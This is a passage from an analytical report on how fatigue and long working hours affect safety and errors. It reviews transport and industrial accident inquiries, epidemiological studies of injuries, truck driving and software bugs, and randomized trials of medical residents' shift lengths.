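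The crew was small because Exxon had been cutting it. Time's *Exxon Valdez* reported that the ship sailed with 24 people on its maiden voyage in 1986 and 20 on its last under Hazelwood, that Exxon planned to cut the crew to 15, and that workdays of 12 to 14 hours had become routine. Exxon argued that automation allowed smaller crews. That may have been true at sea, but deck officers work hardest in port, during loading. The Oil & Gas Journal reported in 1990 that the NTSB found the Coast Guard had approved the smaller crew without considering that work.

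According to the same account, the board concluded that Exxon had "manipulated" the information on maintenance and crew overtime that it sent to the Coast Guard. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission mentions a similar criticism, that the company had manipulated overtime records to make smaller crews easier to justify. Exxon had a clear incentive to do so, because it wanted smaller crews and the overtime it reported could have been evidence that the ship needed more people.

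### Weighing the master's part

Most people remember the Exxon Valdez for its captain's drinking. Captain Hazelwood drank in at least two bars in Valdez that day, and the pilot smelled alcohol on his breath. The Los Angeles Times' *Tanker Sailors Say They’re Being Pushed to Limits of Safety* reports that tests about ten hours after the grounding found excessive alcohol in his blood and urine. Moore cites an NTSB estimate that Hazelwood's blood alcohol was about 0.285% when he boarded, which is very high. Yet the taxi driver and the guard at the terminal gate noticed nothing wrong. A jury later acquitted Hazelwood of operating a vessel while intoxicated, but the NTSB concluded that alcohol had impaired his judgment.

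The captain should not have left the bridge, whether or not he was drunk. Company policy required two officers there, and he left only one, an inexperienced third mate, to take the ship between an ice field and a reef. If the captain had stayed, he would probably have noticed within a minute or two that the ship was not turning. A well-rested third mate might also have noticed in time, but this is less certain because he would still have had the same two jobs to do.

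In its statement of probable cause, the board listed the third mate's failure to maneuver the ship because of fatigue and excessive workload, the master's failure to provide a proper watch because of alcohol, and Exxon's failure to provide a fit master and a rested and sufficient crew. It also blamed the traffic service and the lack of effective pilotage. The accident is therefore fair evidence that a thinly staffed ship had nobody in reserve when one officer made a mistake, but it is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests that lost sleep caused the mistake.

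Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. On tankers, the act limits officers and crew to 15 hours of work in any 24 and 36 hours in any 72, except in emergencies and drills. Administrative work counts toward the total. The 72-hour limit is probably more useful, because it restricts consecutive long days. But it still allows an officer to work six hours on and six hours off, which adds up to exactly 36 hours in 72, as long as the officer does no extra work. The NTSB had told Exxon to forbid that schedule for officers who shared navigation and cargo watches.

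### Colgan Air 3407: where the pilots slept

On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop flying from Newark to Buffalo, New York, crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. During the approach, the pilots let the speed drop until the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn that the wing was close to stalling. A pilot should respond to this warning by lowering the nose and adding power. The captain pulled the nose up instead, and the airplane stalled.

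The captain lived near Tampa, Florida, and worked out of Newark. He had flown up on February 9 and slept in the company's crew room at the airport before a 05:30 start. He spent the next night in a Buffalo hotel and had another early start. His duty on February 11 ended at about 15:44, which gave him more than 21 hours off before his next trip. He apparently spent that night in the crew room too. It had couches, recliners and a television, and Colgan's regional chief pilot called it inadequate for rest before a trip. The captain logged into a company computer at 21:51, 03:10 and 07:26, so he can't have slept for more than about five hours at a stretch. When the plane crashed at about 22:17, he had been awake for at least 15 hours and it was near his normal bedtime.

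The first officer had recently moved to her parents' home near Seattle. She got up between 09:00 and 10:00 Pacific time on February 11 and left Seattle that evening in a spare seat on a cargo flight. She changed planes in Memphis in the middle of the night and reached Newark at 06:23 Eastern time. Witnesses said she slept for 90 minutes on the first flight and throughout the second. At 13:05 she texted that she had slept for six hours on a recliner in the crew room. She may have had about nine hours of sleep in the 24 hours before the accident, split into three periods.

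The pilots' roster was legal. Colgan Air insisted that any fatigue was not due to their work schedule, which gave them rest periods "far in excess" of the federal requirements. The schedule did provide those hours, but both pilots had avoided paying for a place to stay in Newark. The first officer had earned $15,800 in the previous year. Of the 137 Colgan pilots who worked out of Newark, 93 commuted, 29 of them from at least 1,000 miles away. The NTSB held the pilots responsible for resting in an unsuitable place and criticized Colgan for not dealing with the risks of a base where most pilots commuted.

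### What the board decided about Colgan

The NTSB answered the test's first question with a fairly clear yes. It found that fatigue likely impaired the pilots' performance, but that the extent of the impairment and its contribution to their errors "cannot be conclusively determined" (finding 24).

Investigators had found evidence for and against fatigue. Colleagues described both pilots as competent, so their poor flying that night was out of character. Failing to notice the falling speed and reacting wrongly to the warning are typical of fatigue. But the pilots talked in a lively way throughout the flight, neither complained of tiredness, and the recorder picked up only two yawns in two hours. They also caught some small problems, including a check that an earlier crew had missed. Another Colgan crew made the same basic monitoring error a month later. The captain had also failed several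 flight tests over the years, and the investigators saw his errors as consistent with that pattern.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the Colgan Air 3407 crash was the captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker. The board listed four contributing factors: the crew's failure to monitor airspeed, their breach of the rule against unrelated conversation at low altitude, the captain's poor management of the flight, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions. Fatigue appears in the findings and recommendations, but not as the probable cause or a contributing factor. People often mistakenly call it the official cause, perhaps because the crash led to new duty and rest rules for pilots and a study of commuting.

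The NTSB deliberately left fatigue out of the contributing factors in the Colgan crash. AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot’s Actions Caused Colgan Crash* reports that the board split over the question at its hearing. Deborah Hersman, the chair, wanted fatigue included, but the board sided with Robert Sumwalt, a former airline pilot, who replied that a crew can be fatigued without the fatigue affecting how they perform.

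In a written statement attached to the report, Hersman estimated that the captain had a sleep debt of six to 12 hours. She thought the first officer had slept for at most 8.5 of the previous 34 hours. That total included five hours in the crew room, which Hersman doubted because a flight attendant remembered talking to the first officer there late that morning. Since everyone agreed that the pilots were tired and had made the kinds of errors tired people make, Hersman thought the board should name fatigue as a factor. She saw no need to determine how much it had contributed.

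Her most effective argument was that the board did not demand such precision elsewhere. The board listed the pilots' conversation as a contributing factor, saying it had created an environment in which errors went unnoticed. But nobody could measure that effect either, and the pilots had stopped chatting at least two minutes before control was lost. The board had also cited fatigue without measuring it in earlier cases, including a 1999 collision between a truck and a train at Bourbonnais, Illinois, and a fatal 2004 commuter airline crash at Kirksville, Missouri. The Kirksville pilots had also chatted throughout their flight, so lively talk doesn't rule out fatigue.

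Hersman also recalled that investigators had been slow to accept the dangers of alcohol. In a 1967 collision in California that killed 20 people, the driver at fault had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.15%. Investigators decided that he was not drunk because he had driven around town and talked with friends beforehand. They listed alcohol only as a contributing factor. She thought the board was now making the same kind of mistake about fatigue.

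Sumwalt's distinction is still logically correct, and the alternative explanations were unusually strong in this case. Hersman's test requires only that fatigue was present and that the errors were consistent with it. Fatigue can produce so many kinds of error that almost any mistake by a tired crew would meet that test. But if the board required proof that a rested crew would have done better, it could almost never cite fatigue, because such proof rarely exists. Hersman was right that the board was inconsistent, although it could also have fixed that by applying a stricter standard to the conversation. Colgan 3407 is much better evidence that pilots can be tired within the legal limits than that fatigue caused the crash.

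### Guantanamo Bay: fatigue in the probable cause

The NTSB did blame fatigue for the crash of a cargo flight at the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba, on August 18, 1993. The captain lost control of the DC-8 in a steep turn toward the runway, and it hit the ground about a quarter of a mile short. All three crew members survived with serious injuries. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), begins its statement of probable cause with the crew's impaired judgment, decision-making and flying ability "due to the effects of fatigue". According to Rosekind, this was the first aviation accident in which the board cited fatigue as a probable cause.

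The evidence of fatigue was much stronger than at Buffalo. The crew had been on duty for about 18 hours. According to the accident report, cited in Albright's *Case Study American International Airways 808* (2014), the captain had been awake for 23.5 of the previous 28.5 hours, the first officer for 19 of 25 and the flight engineer for 21 of 27. The captain survived and testified that he had felt lethargic and indifferent. During the approach he kept looking for an out-of-order strobe light that marked the edge of the base, while his colleagues warned him about the speed. Fatigue is known to narrow attention in this way, although the broken light and the difficult approach also played a part.

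The rules also mattered more in this case than at Buffalo, where the pilots had had plenty of time off and used it badly. A crew on a domestic flight could be on duty for at most 16 hours in 24, but the limit for this flight was 24 hours because Guantanamo Bay counted as an international destination. The company planned for the same crew to fly the empty airplane back to Atlanta, for a total of about 24 hours on duty, and no duty limit applied to an empty return flight. The law allowed a schedule that would have exhausted almost anyone, and the board therefore listed the inadequacy of the regulations as a contributing factor.

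Crew members' own remarks can help decide such cases. After a cargo airplane crashed on approach to Birmingham, Alabama, in 2013, killing both pilots, the NTSB listed fatigue among four contributing factors. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that both pilots had complained of fatigue before the accident and discussed their tiredness during the flight. The Colgan pilots left no such remarks, but tired people tend to underrate their own impairment, so the lack of remarks is weak evidence that the pilots were alert.

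### Clapham Junction and Texas City

In the transport accidents above, the error came minutes or seconds before the crash, but fatigue can also lead to a mistake that stays hidden for days. On the morning of December 12, 1988, near Clapham Junction in London, a signal that should have been red showed the driver of a crowded commuter train a clear line. The train ran into the back of another, and a third, empty train hit the wreckage. The accident killed 35 people and injured nearly 500.

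Anthony Hidden, the lawyer who led the public inquiry, traced the fault to a loose wire. While rewiring a relay room two weeks earlier, a technician had disconnected an old wire at one end but left it attached at the other. Later work nearby pushed the bare end back against its old terminal, where it fed current to the signal circuit. The technician had taken one day off in the previous 13 weeks. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) concludes that constantly working weekends as well as weekdays had dulled the technician's concentration.

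Hidden also found that some of the technician's errors, such as failing to cut old wires back, were long-standing habits that nobody had corrected. Fatigue can't explain those habits, though it might explain why he forgot one end of the wire that day. Someone else was supposed to count the wires afterward, which should have caught the mistake, but nobody did. British Rail later adopted limits of 12 hours a shift, 72 hours a week and 13 shifts in any 14 days, which railway staff still call the Hidden limits.

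The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on March 23, 2005, killed 15 people and injured 180. While restarting a unit that processed gasoline components, operators pumped liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, and vapor from the liquid ignited. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, concluded in its 2007 final report that the operators were probably fatigued. They had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, or 84 hours a week. The control board operator was sleeping five to six hours a night, about as much as the six-hour group in the Pennsylvania experiment, but for twice as many days.

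The error is consistent with the operators' severe lack of sleep. They concentrated on the pressure in the tower and did not realize that the tower was filling up. But a faulty gauge also showed the liquid level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. One person was also running three units from the control board. A rested operator would have been more likely to compare the flow in with the flow out and suspect a problem, but nobody can say how much more likely. BP had no limit on consecutive days of work at the refinery. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that the industry write a standard on fatigue, and the American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010.

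Texas City and Clapham resemble ordinary industrial overtime more closely than an overnight cargo flight does. In both cases, people worked long hours for weeks, with their employer's knowledge, to finish a large job.

### Hindsight, and the crews who did not crash

All these inquiries began with a disaster and worked backward, which makes them vulnerable to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and asking how likely each possible outcome had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Hidden warned in his report that almost any human decision can look foolish in hindsight.

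In fatigue investigations, hindsight mainly changes which facts seem important. Two yawns in two hours would mean nothing on an ordinary flight. Over any three days, most working adults have a late night, an early start or a poor night's sleep, and an investigator looking for one will usually find it. An inquiry can also miss fatigue if it finds a dramatic cause, such as a drinking captain, and doesn't look hard at anyone's sleep. The NTSB said in 1999 that counts of fatigue accidents were likely to be too low.

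A careful investigator can partly guard against hindsight, but investigating a single accident provides no comparison group. Suppose the crew was tired in 30 out of 100 accidents. If crews are tired on 15% of all flights, a tired crew is about 2.4 times as likely to have an accident as a rested one. If crews are tired on 30% of flights, tired and rested crews are equally likely to have one. The accident files can't show which is true, because they don't cover the flights that landed safely.

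The inquiries contain hints that tired crews were common. Dozens of Colgan's pilots commuted to Newark, and the first officer had made the same overnight journey before without incident. The NTSB found conditions likely to cause fatigue on many other Exxon ships, and tankers had carried Alaskan oil through Prince William Sound more than 8,700 times with no major disaster. At Clapham, heavy weekend overtime was widespread in the technician's department. A list of accidents with tired crews, however long, therefore cannot show how much fatigue raises the risk. Fatigue can still be dangerous, since a serious accident usually takes several failures at once and most tired people get away with their mistakes.

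The NTSB's 1994 study compared crews who had been awake longer with crews who had been awake for less time. The two groups differed significantly in the number and types of errors they made. However, every crew in the study had been in a major accident. To estimate how much more often tired crews crash, researchers also need to know how long crews who did not crash had been awake.

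## Field studies of long hours, injuries and errors

Epidemiologists count uneventful shifts as well as those that ended badly, so they can make comparisons that accident files don't allow. But they know much less about each case, usually only how long someone worked and whether they got hurt. In most of these studies, nobody assigned the hours at random, so people who worked long hours may differ from the others in their jobs, their health or their willingness to admit a mistake.

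### Injuries by shift, night and hour

*Shift work, safety and productivity* (Folkard and Tucker, 2003) reviewed the evidence from industry and concluded that safety declines over successive night shifts, with more hours on duty and more time since the last break. *Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours on Injuries* (Folkard and Lombardi, 2006) quantified these trends. It used only studies in which the danger of the work and the chance of reporting an injury seemed to stay constant across shifts, or which corrected for the differences.

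Few studies meet that standard. Factories often have fewer people working at night, give them longer and safer production runs, and put the newest employees on the night shift. Night workers may also report fewer of their injuries. At one engineering company that Folkard and Lombardi describe, workers reported far fewer injuries at night, although the work seemed equally dangerous. During the day, a female nurse treated the mostly male workforce at the company's clinic. The clinic was closed at night, so injured workers had to go to the male security guards at the gatehouse for first aid, and many probably didn't go for minor cuts.

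In the studies that passed, workers on eight-hour shifts had about 15% more accidents and injuries in the afternoon than in the morning, and 28% more at night. Over a run of nights, the risk was 6% higher on the second night than on the first, 17% higher on the third and 36% higher on the fourth. The risk also rose over a run of day shifts, but it was only 17% higher on the fourth day than on the first. Only two small studies followed workers past the fourth night. Both found a lower risk on the fifth, so the effect of a longer run of nights is uncertain.

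Sleep debt probably explains part of this, since people tend to sleep badly by day, but it can't explain all of it. Folkard and Lombardi note that people also sleep much less before a morning shift than before an afternoon one, yet have the fewest accidents on the morning shift.

On average, an hour of a 10-hour shift is 13% riskier than an hour of an eight-hour shift, and an hour of a 12-hour shift is 27.5% riskier. *Doctors’ Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* cites a 2011 review that found that the risk of accidents was twice as high at around 12 hours as at eight. The two findings are compatible because the first figures are averages over the whole shift. If each of the first eight hours carries an average risk of 1, the total risk is 11.3 for a 10-hour shift and 15.3 for a 12-hour shift. The 11th and 12th hours therefore add 4, or 2 each, which is double the average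 for the first eight. Most of a 12-hour shift is about as safe as a normal one, and the extra risk is concentrated at the end.

Breaks may matter as much as shift length. In an engineering plant where people worked two hours between breaks, the risk of injury was twice as high in the last half hour before a break as in the first half hour after one. The result held on both day and night shifts, but it comes from a single plant.

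### Risk per hour and risk per week

People who work longer have more time to get hurt, even if no hour is more dangerous than any other. Studies of long hours often fail to separate this effect of exposure from the effect of fatigue.

Suppose a warehouse has 100 workers on five eight-hour days a week, and one injury for every 10,000 hours of work. Over 50 weeks they work 200,000 hours and have 20 injuries. The manager then moves everyone to five 12-hour days, so they work 300,000 hours over the same period. If each hour stayed as safe as before, there would be 30 injuries. Folkard and Lombardi estimate that each hour on this schedule is 28% riskier than in a standard week, so there would be about 38. Each worker's weekly risk nearly doubles, but more than half of the increase comes from working more hours.

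A worker deciding whether to take the job should look at the weekly risk, but a manager who needs 300,000 hours of work should compare the long shifts with hiring 50 more people at 40 hours a week. If the new workers were as careful as the current ones, the 150 of them would have about 30 injuries in total. So the long shifts account for about eight of the 18 extra injuries, and the other ten come from the additional hours worked.

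The table gives Folkard and Lombardi's estimates of risk per hour for several schedules. Multiplying each by the hours worked gives the risk per week. A standard week of five eight-hour days counts as 1 in both columns.

| Schedule | Hours per week | Risk per hour | Risk per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 8-hour days | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six 8-hour days | 48 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Four 12-hour days | 48 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
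| Four 12-hour nights | 48 | 1.55 | 1.86 |
| Six 10-hour days | 60 | 1.16 | 1.74 |
| Five 12-hour days | 60 | 1.28 | 1.92 |
| Five 12-hour nights | 60 | 1.62 | 2.43 |

Folkard and Lombardi estimated that an hour in a 48-hour week of long nights is riskier than an hour in a 60-hour week of long days. This is a good argument against relying on a weekly cap alone. Their model assumes that the effects of night work, shift length and successive shifts can be added together, and that people get a break every four hours. They said it needed more validation before general use.

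### Jobs with overtime

*The impact of overtime and long work hours on occupational injuries* (Dembe, Erickson and colleagues, 2005) covers a much broader range of work. It uses data from a long-running survey of Americans aged 14 to 22 in 1979. Between 1987 and 2000, 10,793 of them described about 110,000 jobs, including their usual hours and any work-related injury or illness.

After adjusting for age, sex, region, occupation and industry, Dembe and colleagues found that jobs with overtime had a 61% higher injury rate than jobs without it. The rate was 37% higher in jobs with days of at least 12 hours and 23% higher in jobs with weeks of at least 60 hours. They concluded that jobs with long hours are not riskier merely because they are concentrated in dangerous industries or because people who work longer spend more time at risk.

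The second part of that conclusion is doubtful. The study measured injuries per 100 worker-years. Soon's *Does Overtime Cause Injuries, or Do Hazardous Jobs Use More of It?*, a research summary from a scheduling company, points out that counting by calendar year does not fully adjust for hours at risk. Someone who works 60 hours a week works 50% more hours per year than someone who works 40, and would be expected to have 50% more injuries per year if every hour were equally dangerous. Before adjustment, the rate was 7.5 injuries per 100 worker-years in jobs with weeks of 60 hours or more and 5.8 in other jobs, a difference of only 29%. If a worker-year means a calendar year in the job, people on very long weeks apparently had fewer injuries per hour.

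Dembe and colleagues also found that injuries rose steadily with hours, but by about as much as one would expect from the extra exposure alone, so the rise is not strong evidence that long hours are harmful. Each additional five hours a week above 40 went with about 0.7 more injuries per 100 worker-years. That is roughly an eighth of 5.8, and five hours is an eighth of 40.

This doesn't show that long hours are safe. People who can keep up a 60-hour week for years are probably healthier than average, and some of them are managers who spend the day at a desk. A survey of British aircraft maintenance engineers found that heart symptoms were less common among those who worked longer hours. Folkard, who ran the survey, attributed this to the fittest people taking on the longest hours. The same selection could hide an effect of fatigue on injuries.

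The 61% figure for overtime has a different weakness. It is much higher than the figure for 60-hour weeks, although many jobs with overtime involve only a few extra hours. From 1994 on, the survey counted a job as having overtime if the worker usually received overtime pay. In the United States, hourly workers are far more likely to get overtime pay than salaried professionals, and they do more physical work. The researchers adjusted for occupation, but only by sorting jobs into high-risk and low-risk groups, so a hospital orderly and an accountant could both count as low-risk.

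*Safety incidents associated with extended working hours* (Matre, Skogstad and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 studies and pooled the better ones on each question. Working more than 12 hours a day was associated with a 24% higher risk of accidents, near-accidents and injuries than working eight or fewer. Working more than 55 hours a week was also associated with a 24% higher risk, but the confidence interval ran from a 2% decrease to a 57% increase. There was little or no increase for weeks of 41 to 54 hours, or for days of more than eight hours in general.

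These results are fragile. When Matre and colleagues added the studies with a high risk of bias, the weekly result became statistically significant and the daily one was no longer significant. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for nearly every comparison and very low for weeks of 41 to 48 hours. Fifteen of the 22 studies also mixed day workers with people who worked evenings or nights, which makes it hard to separate the effect of long hours from the effect of evening or night work.

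Comparing workers with themselves over time is one way to account for differences between people. Mikko Härmä and colleagues (2020) did this for 18,700 injuries among Finnish hospital employees, using payroll records for the weeks before each injury. According to Soon, longer shifts were associated with 22% higher odds of injury, while weekly hours made no difference. This rules out the explanation that accident-prone people choose long shifts. It doesn't fully solve the exposure problem, because a worker has four more hours in which to get hurt on a 12-hour shift than on an eight-hour one.

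### Interns after shifts of 24 hours or more

American medical interns, who are in their first year after medical school, are unusually good subjects for this kind of comparison because their schedules change from month to month and include some extremely long shifts. Laura Barger and colleagues recruited 2,737 of them in 2002 and collected 17,003 monthly reports on their hours, sleep, crashes and mistakes. Shifts of at least 24 hours of continuous work, which the researchers called extended, lasted 32 hours on average.

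In their 2005 paper on road crashes, Barger and colleagues compared interns' drives home after extended shifts with those after shorter ones. The odds of a crash were 2.3 times as high after an extended shift, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 3.3. The drive home is the same length after either kind of shift, so exposure is not much of a problem. Each intern also served as their own control, and according to Matre and colleagues, records confirmed some of the crashes. The shifts probably ended at different times of day, so traffic may have differed, but this is still the most convincing result in this group of studies.

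The odds of a near miss were 5.9 times as high, but this figure is harder to interpret. Folkard and Lombardi ask why near misses should increase so much more than crashes, and suggest that a tired driver may see an ordinary situation as dangerous because he feels less able to cope with it. The crash figure is safer to quote because drivers are less likely to be mistaken about whether a crash happened.

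Barger, Ayas and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, used the same monthly reports to study harm to patients. Interns reported at least one significant error due to fatigue in 3.8% of months with no extended shifts, 9.8% of months with one to four, and 16% of months with five or more. Compared with months without extended shifts, the odds of reporting such an error were 3.5 times as high with one to four and 7.5 times as high with five or more. Interns reported fatigue-related errors that harmed a patient in 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% of months, respectively.

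Longer exposure can't account for increases of this size, because interns worked 43% more hours in months with five or more extended shifts (about 79 a week) than in months with none (about 56).

The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because the survey asked interns whether they believed that "sleep deprivation or fatigue" had caused them to make a significant error. An intern who has just worked three 30-hour shifts is more likely to blame fatigue for the same mistake than one who has been sleeping at home. The survey asked separately about errors with other causes. The odds of those were only 1.4 times as high in months with five or more extended shifts, and the odds of harm to patients from them did not clearly rise.

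Relabeling can't explain the whole increase, though. If interns had only started blaming fatigue for mistakes they would have made anyway, they should have attributed fewer errors to other causes, but they attributed slightly more. Total reported errors must therefore have risen in the months with long shifts, although tired interns may also have been quicker to think they had made a mistake.

Interns may also have had more chances to make serious errors in those months. They might spend a month with many extended shifts in intensive care, and a month without any in radiology or an outpatient clinic. To check this, Barger and colleagues looked only at months on hospital wards. But the odds ratios they report, 3.5 and 7.5, and the confidence intervals are identical to the overall ones. That would be a surprising coincidence with less data, so the check deserves little weight.

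The sleep figures are also puzzling. Interns reported about 179 hours of sleep in months with no extended shifts and 177 in months with one to four, yet the odds of a fatigue-related error more than tripled. Perhaps missing a whole night raises the risk whatever the monthly total, which would fit the laboratory evidence on long wakefulness. The figures would also fit a bias in reporting. Interns were short of sleep even in their easier months, and in 46% of the months without extended shifts they reported falling asleep in at least one lecture.

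Fewer than one in five interns volunteered when the researchers contacted them, and those worried about working hours may have been keener to join. This matters less than it would in an ordinary survey, because an intern would have distorted the comparison only by reporting more errors specifically in the months with long shifts.

*Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours* (Mul Fedele, López Gabeiras and colleagues, 2023) lacked that safeguard. It surveyed 661 Argentine residents once, in 2011 and 2012. Residents who slept less than six hours on working days had 66% higher odds of reporting a medical error in the past week, and those with more than six on-call shifts a month had 87% higher odds. These results point the same way as the American ones, but the survey compared different people, so residents with more on-call shifts may have had sicker patients or less supervision.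 A resident who is upset about a mistake may also sleep badly because of it. A third of the sample skipped the questions about errors.

### Truck crashes by hour of driving

Regulators who limit driving time want to know whether a driver's tenth hour is more dangerous than the fifth. Researchers have reached different answers, largely because they have measured different things.

Ian Jones and Howard Stein studied crashes of large trucks in Washington State in the 1980s. They compared each truck that crashed with trucks that passed the same place at the same time of day a week later. Drivers who had driven for more than eight hours had almost twice the crash risk of those who had driven for less. In 1993, Tzuoo-Ding Lin, Paul Jovanis and Chun-Zin Yang found in one trucking firm's records that crash risk was lowest in the first four hours of driving and rose after that.

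Later researchers put cameras and sensors in trucks and got less clear results. Richard Hanowski and colleagues reported in 2009 that drivers had no more critical incidents in the 11th hour of driving than in the 10th, and that incidents were most common in the first hour. Susan Soccolich and colleagues (2013) used similar equipment to follow 97 drivers from three companies. They found that incidents increased over the working day but that breaks reduced them, so the hour of driving alone does not fully account for the risk.

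The studies probably disagree in large part because they measured different outcomes. Serious crashes are too rare to study in a hundred trucks, so the later researchers mostly counted near-crashes and sudden maneuvers such as hard braking. These happen often in heavy traffic, which drivers may meet more in the first hour, as they leave a city or depot. A driver who falls asleep on an empty road in his tenth hour may crash without braking at all. Counting hard braking could therefore overstate the risk in the first hour and understate it in the last hours.

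Selection also makes the late hours look safer. A driver who feels sleepy after seven hours may stop for the night, so those still driving in the 11th hour are disproportionately the ones who feel well. Drivers who agree to have a camera in the cab may also be more careful than most. The main weakness of the crash studies is the record of hours, because drivers who have broken the rules have good reason to understate how long they drove.

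Time of day complicates both kinds of study because a driver's tenth hour may fall in the afternoon or near the circadian low. Jones and Stein dealt with this by choosing comparison trucks at the same time of day. Overall, the evidence supports a rise in crash risk after a long drive, but it doesn't identify an hour at which driving becomes unsafe.

### Output and mistakes at a desk

Tired office workers seldom injure anyone, so researchers study their output instead. The best evidence on output comes from factory work. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), the economist John Pencavel reanalyzed First World War records of British munitions workers, most of them women. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week and more slowly after that. People who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56.

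The last 14 hours of such a week were therefore almost wasted, and the workers were exposed to injury for all of them. Pencavel's result is fairly convincing because the army's demand for shells strongly influenced the hours, which makes it less likely that the longest weeks went to unusually strong or weak workers. But turning metal parts on a lathe is repetitive physical work with output that is easy to count. Programming is harder to measure, and a programmer's output can be negative if she writes a bug at midnight that takes a colleague two days to find. Extra hours could stop being useful earlier or later in her job than in a shell factory.

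Jon Eyolfson, Lin Tan and Patrick Lam tried to measure mistakes in code directly in *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?* (2011). They studied two large open-source projects, the Linux kernel and the database PostgreSQL, where programmers submit changes as time-stamped "commits". They looked for commits that fixed a bug and traced the faulty lines back to the commit that had introduced them. Commits made between midnight and 04:00 were significantly more likely to contain bugs, and those made between 07:00 and noon were less likely.

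This fits the experiment in which students wrote worse programs after a night without sleep, but a time stamp is a poor measure of fatigue. Someone who commits code at 02:00 may have got up at noon, or may have written the code that afternoon. People who program at night may also differ from those who program by day. Volunteers who contribute after their day jobs, for example, probably know the project less well than people paid to work on it. Eyolfson and colleagues found that developers who committed code daily introduced fewer bugs, so experience and routine matter too. A stronger test would compare the same programmer's day and night commits on similar tasks, with some record of sleep.

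The evidence on crunch, the long hours before a release, comes mainly from video games. After a game comes out, team members often publish a "postmortem" on what went well and badly. Fábio Petrillo and colleagues analyzed 20 of these in *What Went Wrong?* (2009). Just under half listed crunch as a problem, and about three-quarters listed overambitious plans. The Game Outcomes Project, a survey of about 270 developers in 2014, found that teams that crunched more tended to have worse results, including lower review scores and more delays.

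A badly planned project is likely to produce both crunch and a poor game, so a link between the two does not show that crunch makes games worse. To test whether it does, researchers would need to compare projects that were in equal trouble a few months before release, some of which then crunched while others delayed the game or cut features. Postmortems are also a biased sample, because studios rarely write one for a game they cancelled. They are more useful for showing why crunch happens, since many describe a plan that was too big from the start.

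A newer study suggests that work can expand even without a deadline. Researchers at UC Berkeley followed hundreds of workers at a US technology company for eight months. According to TechSpot, employees who used AI tools worked faster, took on more tasks and worked later into the day. They also had to spend time checking the tools' output. We can't tell from a single company how common this is, and people who were already taking on more work may have been the most eager to use the tools. Working later leads to fatigue mainly when it cuts into sleep or breaks. But checking a machine's output for occasional mistakes is the kind of dull task that tired people do worst.

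## Randomized trials of shorter shifts for medical residents

Randomized trials avoid the main weakness of the field studies because researchers assign the long hours at random. Few employers would agree to this, but American teaching hospitals have done so several times with their residents, doctors who train on the job for three or more years after medical school and are called interns in the first year. Doctors on shorter shifts made fewer serious errors in one trial and more in another, and in the two largest trials shift length made little measurable difference to patients.

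### From the Libby Zion case to the current limits

In March 1984 Libby Zion, an 18-year-old college student, died at New York Hospital within hours of arriving with a fever and agitation. An intern and a second-year resident looked after her overnight, while the senior doctor advised them by telephone. They gave her a painkiller that can interact dangerously with the antidepressant she was taking. The intern had dozens of other patients that night. Zion's father, a journalist, blamed her death on exhausted and unsupervised trainees. A grand jury charged nobody with her death but criticized the hours and the supervision. In 1989 New York State limited residents to 80 hours a week and 24 hours at a stretch.

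The case is weak evidence about fatigue, because a rested intern might not have known about the drug interaction either, and an experienced doctor at the bedside might have prevented the death whatever hours the intern had worked. But it made residents' hours a public issue. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* (Shea, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes New York's rules as the first in the United States to cover all specialties.

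The rest of the United States followed in 2003, when the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), the private body that accredits residency programs, limited residents to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. The averaging allows two weeks of 100 hours followed by two of 60. Residents could work for 24 hours in a row, plus up to six more to hand over patients and attend teaching. New Zealand had limited residents to 72 hours a week since 1985, and the European Union's limit, an average of 48 hours a week, now covers doctors in training.

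In 2008 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended that residents work no more than 16 hours without sleep. The ACGME adopted a 16-hour limit in 2011, but only for interns. It dropped the limit in 2017, again allowing interns to work 24 hours, plus up to four more to hand over patients. The 2017 rules still appear to apply in 2026, together with the requirements that residents average no more than 80 hours a week and at least one day off in seven.

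### Four trials with different comparisons

The table sets out the four main trials. FIRST, iCOMPARE and ROSTERS are acronyms that the researchers chose.

| Trial | Setting | Longest shift | Hours per week | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2004 | Interns in intensive care at one hospital | About 30 hours, against 16 | 85, against 65 | 36% more serious errors with long shifts |
| FIRST, 2016 | 117 surgery programs | No limit, against 16 for interns and 28 for others | Up to 80 on average in both groups | Death or serious complication in 9.1% of patients, against 9.0% |
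| iCOMPARE, 2019 | 63 internal medicine programs | No limit, against 16 for interns and 28 for others | Up to 80 on average in both groups | 12.5% of patients dead within 30 days, against 12.2% |
| ROSTERS, 2020 | Six pediatric intensive care units | 24 hours or more, against 16 | 68, against 62 | 53% more serious errors with short shifts |

### Boston: shorter shifts and an extra intern

Christopher Landrigan and colleagues ran the first of these trials at Brigham and Women's Hospital and published it in 2004 as *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*. On the traditional schedule, interns stayed in the hospital every third night. On the new schedule, they worked day and night shifts of no more than 16 hours. Doctors followed the interns around the clock and noted suspected errors. Other doctors, who did not know which schedule the interns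 were on, then judged how serious each error was.

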